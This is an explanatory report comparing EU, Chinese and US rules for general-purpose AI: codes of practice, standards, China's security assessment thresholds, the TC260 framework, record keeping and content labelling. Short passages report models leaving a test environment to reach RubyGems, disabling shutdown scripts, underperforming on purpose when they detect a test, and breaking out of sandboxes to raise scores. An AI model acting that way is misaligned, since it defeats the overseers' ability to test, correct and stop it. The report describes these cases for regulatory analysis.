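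Both companies have signed the Code, so signing evidently does not spare a provider from formal questions. Signing also does not guarantee compliance. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

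Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. A model still in testing has not been placed on the market, even if it has broken into someone else's computers. The Commission replies that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement.

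To get around part of this argument, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that the AI Office could examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code. These include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. The investigation would be more precise because the commitments are more specific than Article 55, but it would not settle whether the Act covers models in testing. If a court decided that it did not, a broken commitment about such a model would embarrass the company but would probably not support a fine.

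### Whether the Code is voluntary in name only

Meta's complaint points to a broader criticism of the Code, that companies effectively have to follow it even if they don't sign it. A fair amount of evidence supports this. The Commission advises companies that refuse the Code to measure themselves against it. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Read literally, this means that companies that don't sign are still expected to comply with the chapters, though they can choose how.

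The European Commission has also begun to publish the kind of commentary that usually accompanies a statute. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only the eighth commitment in the Safety and Security chapter. Under that commitment, a provider decides who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements are sound. The report interprets the commitment by its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law. These include *effet utile*, the idea that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The report ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist.

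Defenders of the Code can answer that only the Act is binding, and that it would apply even if the Code did not exist. As Paul Weiss points out, the Code is by its own terms only guidance on duties that providers already have, and it adds no new ones. Providers face no penalty for refusing to sign, and the refusals by Meta and xAI show that large companies can do so. A non-signatory has to explain more, but any regulator would need an explanation from a company that chose an unfamiliar method. Without the Code, every provider would have to interpret Article 55 alone and find out from the AI Office afterwards whether it was right.

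The reply is convincing about the signature but less so about the content. Article 55 does not mention the four responsibilities for risk. A company that organised its safety work differently might still comply with the Act, but it would have to persuade officials who use the Code as their reference. The Code's force therefore depends on how readily the AI Office accepts different methods that work equally well. "Voluntary" is a reasonable description if the Office accepts them readily, but the critics are right if it treats each difference as a defect.

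The developer with one model and three markets should prepare the evidence that the Code describes whether or not it signs, because the AI Office will probably ask for something very similar. Once it has done that work, it gives up little by signing, unless it objects to a particular chapter, as xAI did.

### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

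The first standard to be finalised was EN 18286, on quality management. Many guides still list it under its draft name, prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for assigning responsibility, checking work and correcting mistakes. The standard therefore covers how a company is run, and an auditor could check much of a company's compliance without using its product.

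CEN and CENELEC adopted their quality management standard for the EU AI Act on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication at the end of that month. It had no special legal effect until 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal by Implementing Decision 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The citation gave legal weight to following the standard but did not change its text. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, does not have this effect.

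As of October, EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the only harmonised standard under the Act, and the others were still in development. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the subject it covers. The European Commission's revised request links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, on risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Until a cited standard covers human oversight, a company with excellent quality management still has to show separately that a person can oversee its system.

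EN 18286 also does not directly help the provider of a general-purpose model. It becomes relevant when someone uses the model to build a high-risk system. The airline's refund service would not normally be high-risk. If the developer sold the airline a tool that ranked job applicants, that tool would be high-risk, and the developer would have separate European duties for the model and the tool.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Once the Commission cites a standard, that standard helps determine who has complied with a law, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who shaped it. However, more openness could slow the work, and delays have already harmed the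 EU considerably.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Companies were about to face requirements for high-risk systems with no agreed standards for meeting them. The EU responded by postponing the deadlines in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals refer to the delayed preparation of standards. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as the law firm Garrigues reports in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, which was six days before the original deadline.

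The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

CEN and CENELEC have about a year before the first of these dates, and companies need the standards some months earlier to build products that follow them. National governments are also behind. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was in August 2025. This delay matters more for high-risk systems, where national authorities will do much of the enforcement, than for general-purpose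 models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

The Omnibus postponed some obligations but not the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. An airline that buys a high-risk recruitment tool has 16 more months to comply, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside it gets no extra time. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

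## Which Chinese documents apply and how far they bind

A company cannot open a public chat service in China until it has passed a security assessment, and that assessment follows a recommended standard, GB/T 45654. The standard is therefore the most important Chinese document for the developer offering one model in all three markets. The AI Safety Governance Framework gets more attention abroad, but it is only guidance. TC260 has updated it every September since 2024. Chinese companies and research bodies have also written safety commitments and a risk framework, which no authority enforces.

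GB/T 45654 mainly covers the content of a model's answers, such as political or discriminatory material. A company can launch its service without following the documents that cover weapons, hacking and loss of control in most detail.

### Who writes the standards

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, but in practice it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC therefore guides the committee that writes the recommended standards and also decides which services may launch. NIST has no comparable tie to a licensing authority.

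Many others take part in the drafting. The acknowledgements in the 2025 framework list technical institutes close to the government, research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Standards can also start in industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that industry bodies can bring users and security companies together to write association standards, and even sector or national ones.

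The standard for labelling AI-generated content is a mandatory national standard (GB), while GB/T 45654 is only recommended. TC260 also publishes technical documents under its own name, which the committee can write and replace faster because they do not need approval as national standards. One is an emergency response guide for generative AI services. Another is the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the official notice for the 2025 version, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces.

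A document's formal rank does not reliably indicate how far it binds in practice. In February 2024 TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. It ranked below any national standard, but applicants followed it closely because the regulator used it to assess them. TC260 then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which was published in April 2025 and took effect that November.

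### The security assessment and its numbers

The legal duty comes from the CAC's Interim Measures for generative AI services of August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and a filing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In practice, these services include chat services for the general public. Article 4 requires services to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individuals' rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable.

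GB/T 45654 expresses these aims as 31 risks in five groups that closely follow Article 4. It covers the whole life of a model, from collecting training data to monitoring after release.

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI only internally and offers nothing to the public in mainland China. A deployer such as the airline, if it puts an already filed model on its website through a programming interface, normally needs only a simpler registration with the local CAC office. Under TC260-003, providers that built on another company's model were supposed to choose one that had already been through the filing process, which may help explain why Apple's service in China runs on Qwen.

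A provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. The figures that guides usually cite come from TC260-003, so a provider should check them against the current text of GB/T 45654 before it applies. They are as follows:

| What the provider checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by people | none | at least 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
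| Training data, by software | none | at least 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

Before training, the provider examines each source of data and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then samples the data it has collected. After training, the provider asks the model the test questions. People, a keyword filter and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) each check at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must pass each check.

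The 2,000 questions must cover all 31 risks. TC260-003 required at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning political content and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides which risks the remaining 870 cover.

The refusal test includes both questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything sensitive. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that declined to discuss these subjects at all would fail that half of the test.

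A model can score well across the whole bank and still fail every question on one risk. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about one kind of discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these. A model that failed all 25 but got everything else right would score about 97%. A provider that cares about a particular risk should therefore report its results risk by risk, even though passing does not require it.

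The Chinese test sets its pass mark in advance, unlike the AI RMF and the EU's Code of Practice, so applicants know more precisely what they have to achieve. Zhang and colleagues see these thresholds as a precedent that regulators could extend to more severe threats. They write that Chinese measures currently target mainly harms from content and security failures and do little to prevent catastrophes.

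This limits what a developer can reuse. The AI Office in Brussels has little interest in a question bank on core socialist values, and a report on whether a model could help build a biological weapon does not answer the questions in a Chinese filing. Records of where the training data came from are more useful in both places.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, reports in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) that the framework's purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and others. The framework set out principles, risks, technical and governance measures to address them, and safety guidelines. It divided the risks into those inherent in the technology,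 such as biased training data, and those that arise from its use.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it added a third category, derivative risks, for wider effects on society such as job losses and energy demand. But Geopolitechs counts three categories in version 1.0, which mentioned employment only briefly.

The 2025 version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. It reorganised the safety guidelines, which version 1.0 had divided into separate advice for developers, providers and users. Version 2.0 instead arranged more than 30 measures by the stages of a system's life. For example, a developer should be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

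Version 2.0 went further on catastrophic risks too. It warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also made preventing loss of control a principle.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the basic structure of the previous version. It has five principles, three categories of risk, technical countermeasures, governance measures and guidelines for four stages: developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it and using it. Three appendices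 cover the grading of risks, the management of AI agents and the principles of trustworthy AI.

The main addition in version 3.0 is a separate list of risks from agents, including excessive permissions, misread instructions, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Robots and other AI with a physical body also get their own list. The document describes reported cases in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. On this point the Chinese guidance is more up to date than NIST's generative AI profile.

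The concern extends beyond TC260. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic researchers drew attention in China, where policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks.

Some of the framework has little to do with how a developer builds its model. One safety risk listed in Version 3.0 is that "certain countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The United States is the obvious target, and an American regulator is unlikely to ask developers for evidence about this risk.

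### What version 3.0 says about grading, testing and open models

Version 3.0 grades risk by where an application is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and calls for measures to match the grade. The same model would probably get a lower grade answering refund questions for one airline than helping to run a national power grid.

A Chinese grade depends on both capability and use, which the EU treats separately, so neither a training figure nor a description of the intended use would be enough to predict it. The criteria are still general. Version 2.0 asked sector regulators to adapt them, and ten days after its release TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

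Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that the approach to testing combines a company's own assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. The tests should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does. Under the filing route, providers already assess their services before officials review the results. Version 3.0 would make outside verification a regular part of the process and extend it to more kinds of risk.

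Some of the tests are not ready, and a third party can verify little without an agreed test. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said in the same CNR report that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Sheehan and Singer similarly pointed out that version 2.0 called for a safety assessment system although the science of measuring AI risks was immature in China and everywhere else.

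Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so the framework's treatment of open models matters more in China than elsewhere. Version 3.0 describes weaknesses in both open and closed models. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. With an open model, users can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

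Sources differ on what TC260's framework recommends for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. In a television interview reprinted by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the interviewer said that TC260's framework itself specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. Either way, the framework carries no penalties, so a prohibited use binds a person who downloads a model only if a law or the model's licence also forbids it.

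### How well the framework predicts later rules

Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. They expect China to turn it into binding requirements much faster than the United States does with NIST's guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer think this suggests that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it has an official English translation.

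Geopolitechs was more cautious in its analysis of version 2.0. It said the government had become much more careful about AI policy while academics continued to debate it intensely. In its view, the CAC had not rushed to add binding rules after those on generative AI, and used the annual updates to keep its influence. Yet Geopolitechs also thought version 1.0 was useful mainly as preparation for more detailed rules. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon the rules will come and how binding they will be.

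Some later events support Sheehan and Singer. Version 2.0 warned about emotional dependence on human-like AI, and ten months later binding regulations on AI companions took effect. In October 2025, a month after version 2.0, China added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to its Cybersecurity Law. But version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, so later rules were very likely to deal with at least one of them.

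The labelling standards and GB/T 45654 are weaker evidence of the framework's influence than they look, because both would probably exist without it. Sheehan and Singer point to the labelling standards, which TC260 completed after version 1.0, but China had required labels on some synthetic content since 2023. GB/T 45654 grew out of a document older than the framework.

Sheehan and Singer themselves note that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Catastrophic risks have not yet done so, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require companies to test for them. The framework is therefore a better guide to what concerns officials than to what they will make compulsory. A draft standard with a working group behind it is a stronger sign that a requirement is coming.

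Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 of the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies, although it is not mandatory. A developer that wants to sell an agent in China would do well to compare its safeguards with the framework's appendix on agents before any new rule appears, since officials may already use the appendix to assess them.

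### Commitments and a framework from outside government

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the weaknesses they found. The tests include red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, none of which has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

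The signatories' promises became more specific in July 2025, when an updated version of their commitments was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the conference as China's flagship AI event, with strong political backing. The new text calls for closer assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies keep these commitments. For example, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results.

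The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more detailed. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published version 1.0 in July 2025 as an example for developers of general-purpose models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Version 2.0, from July 2026, sets out six stages for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and assigning responsibility for the whole process.

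The framework's thresholds cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code singles out almost the same four areas, but includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons alongside biological ones. A developer that has done the testing for the Code's Safety and Security chapter would therefore have much of the evidence needed to follow this framework, though no Chinese authority requires that evidence.

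Adoption of the framework has been limited. The laboratory applies it in its own research, including *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the risks of current models. The clearest sign of interest from a commercial developer is the framework's companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

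The companion was necessary because many measures in the main framework assume that the developer controls access to its model, can monitor its use and can withdraw it. None of this is possible once others have downloaded the model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious thresholds before release and some monitoring afterwards by the platforms that host models. They leave out loss of control because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

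Z.AI helped write the companion, but that does not oblige it to hold back a model that crosses a red line. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. Each developer would have to announce in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. If the regulators agreed, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework would be an obvious starting point.

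## Keeping records and marking AI-generated content

Tracing an AI output back to its origin requires records of four things: where the training data came from, how the developer built the model, how people used it and which outputs it produced. Data records and model documentation prepared for one market can be reused fairly well in another. Logs are less reusable because a company operating in China may have to keep logs there that it should delete in Europe.

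The rules on marking outputs are the most exact, and China's even specify the height of the letters in a label. A developer can still put all the marks that China, the EU and California ask for into one image file. But when people share the file, platforms and simple tools remove much of the marking.

### Where the training data came from

The EU asks for a public record and a more detailed one for officials. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider publishes a summary of its training data using the Commission's template. The provider names its main datasets and lists the internet domains it took the most material from (the top 10% for a large company). The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a model may have been trained on their work.

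The Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form covers the same data in more depth. The provider describes how it obtained and selected the data, how much there was, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. The provider gives most of this information only to authorities that ask for it.

Chinese officials want paperwork for each source of training data. Under TC260-003, the forerunner of GB/T 45654, providers needed a licence for open datasets, a contract for purchased data, a collection record for scraped data and users' authorisation for their inputs. Providers also had to check the content against the 5% limit on bad material in any source and review the sample of 4,000 items. Under the Interim Measures, they must explain the sources, scale and types of their data to inspectors, but none of this information is made public.

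NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests that organisations document the origin and history of their training data while protecting their trade secrets. It provides no template or deadline. California partly fills this gap with AB 2013, a 2024 law that has required developers to post a summary of their training data online since January 2026.

A single register listing each source's licence, size and collection date could supply the information for all of these documents. Officials may still judge the same data differently. A European official checks whether the developer respected a newspaper's copyright, while a Chinese official also checks whether the articles contain material that is illegal in China. A developer with complete records of a dataset might therefore still have to exclude it from the model it offers in China.

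### Documenting the model

The Model Documentation Form also records the model's architecture and size, and the computing power and energy used to train it. A signatory keeps each version of the form for ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model receive only part of the form, so the airline would learn what the model can and can't do but not every detail of how the developer trained it.

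A Chinese filing describes the service more than the model. Besides the security assessment, the applicant submits its user agreement, its rules for annotating data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. These documents show officials how the company controls answers, but contain little about the model's architecture.

The Generative AI Profile suggests an inventory entry for each system, listing the underlying model and its version, the origin of the data, known faults and the people responsible for oversight. It also suggests a retention policy for test records, and leaves the organisation to decide how long to keep them.

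A developer can reuse much of the European form in an American inventory. It needs new documents for China, though it can copy the data description into them.

### Logging how people use it

If the airline uses the model through a programming interface, the developer may hold only part of the log of a refund conversation. Anyone reconstructing the refusal then needs both companies' logs and a shared request number to match them.

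The AI Act's logging duties concern high-risk systems, which must record events automatically. From December 2027, providers and deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to log every conversation.

Chinese rules apply more widely. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under the 2025 labelling measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a service may supply an image without a visible label if a user asks for one and the service explains the user's duties. It must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

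By contrast, the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) makes logging optional. A signatory that logs outputs must limit the log to the outputs themselves, give users control over it and delete it as soon as it has served its purpose. The code specifies that this measure creates no general duty to keep prompts. Earlier drafts were stricter, and the first required logging or fingerprinting "where necessary", according to Freshfields.

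Keeping logs for six months is therefore compulsory in some cases in China and needs a specific justification in Europe. The developer can use the same log format in both places but should set the deletion date separately for each market.

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training data | Model provider | Public from release | Anyone |
| EU model documentation | Model provider | Ten years after release | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model see part |
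| EU logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer, each for its own logs | At least six months | Authorities on request |
| Chinese records of data sources | Service provider | As long as inspectors can ask for them | Regulators |
| Chinese logs of content supplied without a visible label | Service provider | At least six months | Regulators |
| Inventory under the Generative AI Profile | The organisation | Its own policy decides | Whomever it chooses |
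| California summary of training data | Developer | Public from release | Anyone |

### How labels, metadata and watermarks work

A visible label is the simplest mark. The service draws words or an icon onto the image, or a website displays them beside it. Anyone can read the label without special software, but can also crop it out.

Metadata is descriptive text stored inside a file, such as the date a photograph was taken. A program can write a statement such as "made by AI" into a fixed field, where other programs look for it. Plain metadata is easy to forge, so a provider can sign it. The provider's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. A reader's software recalculates the hash and uses the provider's public key to check the signature against it. If the signature doesn't match the new hash, someone has changed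 the file since the provider signed it.

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The EU's marking code doesn't name this standard, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body for metadata, considers it the only technology that meets the code's criteria.

A watermark is part of the content itself. For an image, the software makes tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern that depends on a secret key. People can't see the changes, but a detector with the key can look for the pattern and estimate how likely the image is to contain the watermark. A screenshot discards the metadata but keeps the pixels, so the watermark may survive.

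A text watermark works through word choice. A language model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In one simple design, a secret key determines which half of all tokens are favoured at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose those. The detector then counts the favoured tokens. Watermarked text should contain more of them than the roughly half expected by chance in unmarked text.

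Suppose 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are favoured. In 200 tokens, that makes 120 instead of the 100 expected in unmarked text, which would happen by chance in only about 3 unmarked texts in 1,000. In 50 tokens, it makes 30 instead of 25, which would happen by chance in about 1 in 10. A short text therefore gives the detector too little evidence.

The EU code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. The company says the mark adds no hidden characters and can't identify a person or a conversation. Critics objected that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is partly why the code exempts them.

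A provider can also store a fingerprint (a condensed description) of each output and compare suspicious files with the stored fingerprints. This works even when someone has removed every mark from a file, but the collection grows with every output and raises privacy questions.

### What China requires

China's labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 both took effect on 1 September 2025. Unusually among the documents a developer has to compare, the standard fixes the wording, position and size of a label. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a label on an image must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese for "generated" or "synthesised". The label must be at an edge or corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the image's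 shortest side.

A video must show such a label from its opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The provider also writes a field called "AIGC" into the file's metadata. The field records whether the content is, may be or probably is AI-generated. It identifies the producer and the distributor and includes a number from each. Two reserved entries can hold security data such as a digital signature. The standard permits watermarks but doesn't require them.

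TC260 published six practice guides in August 2025 to help companies apply this. They cover metadata for different file types, metadata security and detection (MLex, *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*, 2025). The guide for images specifies where the metadata field goes in each format, including which segment of a JPEG file holds it (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, 2025).

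The measures also make platforms responsible for much of the labelling. A platform that finds the metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be. If there is neither but the platform detects traces of AI, it must say that it suspects the content is AI-generated. App stores must check the labelling documents of generative AI apps before listing them. Nobody may maliciously remove or fake a label, or supply tools for doing so.

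### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark every output so that machines can recognise it as AI-generated, and requires deployers to add a visible label in certain cases. The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Based on the figures in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to mark output is the same as for breaching the duties for general-purpose models.

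The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but doesn't specify how to achieve this. According to the marking code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, no single technique is good enough for images, audio and video, so signatories combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Ordinary text, as in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.

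Signatories must also provide a free detector so that people can check whether content is AI-generated, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may bill heavy users for some of the cost. Regulators, journalists and researchers never pay. The detector must not keep a copy of what people submit. For text watermarks, which are less reliable, a signatory may limit access to verified experts, so an ordinary reader may not be able to find out whether a chatbot wrote an article.

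The visible label applies to deep fakes and to some published text. A deep fake here is an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. DLA Piper (2026) explains that images of impossible things need no visible label because no reasonable viewer would take them for real. A text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

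The label's main element is "AI" in capital letters. The Commission offers free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified", and in its user tests people noticed and understood these better than icons without the added word. A deployer may design an equivalent icon, and the code sets no minimum size.

The code has attracted more signatories than the one for general-purpose models. By 18 November 2026 it had 266, of which 103 had signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although Meta refused to sign the general-purpose code. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list. A company that does not sign has to convince national market surveillance authorities that its own method is adequate, and different authorities may assess it separately.

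### What the United States asks for

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) explains watermarks, metadata and detectors and discusses how to test them, but it doesn't prescribe a particular one. No general federal law requires AI companies to mark what their models produce.

California again comes closest to the EU. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment set its effective date as 2 August 2026. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The law doesn't prescribe a technique, but the disclosure must be very hard to remove, to the extent feasible.

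### One image in three markets

Suppose the airline uses the developer's service to create an advertisement, a realistic picture of one of its aircraft flying over Lisbon. The file is a JPEG of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels. Each market would want the following:

| | China | EU, under the marking code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Required, with "AI" and the Chinese for "generated", in characters at least 52 pixels high | Required, because this is a deep fake; "AI" in capitals, clearly visible | The provider must offer one |
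| Metadata | "AIGC" field with producer, distributor and content numbers | Signed, time-stamped statement that AI made or altered the image | Hidden disclosure of provider, system, version, time and identifier |
| Invisible watermark | Encouraged | Required | Not required by name |
| Who adds the visible label | The service provider | The airline | The user, if the user wants one |
| Detection | Platforms check uploads | Provider offers a free detector | Provider offers a free detector |

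The order of the steps matters. The developer generates the picture with an invisible watermark, then draws the label, perhaps "AI GENERATED" above "AI生成", in the top right corner. That position satisfies the Chinese rule on edges and corners and is the example in the European code. Next, the developer writes the Chinese field into the metadata, naming either the airline or itself as the producer, depending on who provides the service. Finally, it signs the whole file in the C2PA format and includes the system's name and version for California.

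The Chinese field and the C2PA record can both go in the same JPEG file because they occupy different parts of it. The developer can also use one content number for both China and California. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* notes that no worldwide system exists for numbering individual pieces of content, so the developer can issue its own number.

As written, the texts allow a single file to comply in all three markets at the time the developer creates it. But a visible label in Chinese would look out of place in a European newspaper, so most companies will probably use the same hidden marks everywhere and change the visible label for each market.

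A Chinese platform can break the developer's C2PA signature by following the law. When it publishes the image, it has to add its own name and a number to the metadata. The signature normally covers that metadata, so the addition breaks it. If someone then opens the image in Europe, the software will report that the file has changed since the developer signed it, even though nobody has acted dishonestly. The platform could prevent this by adding its own signed C2PA record, but Chinese rules don't require it to. Without that record, the watermark would have to show where the image came from.

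The two systems also differ on personal use. In China, a passenger who makes the same picture for fun and posts it online must declare that it is AI-generated. The EU's AI Act does not require the passenger to label it, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

### How the marks fail

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose. It can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* points out. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real footage, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

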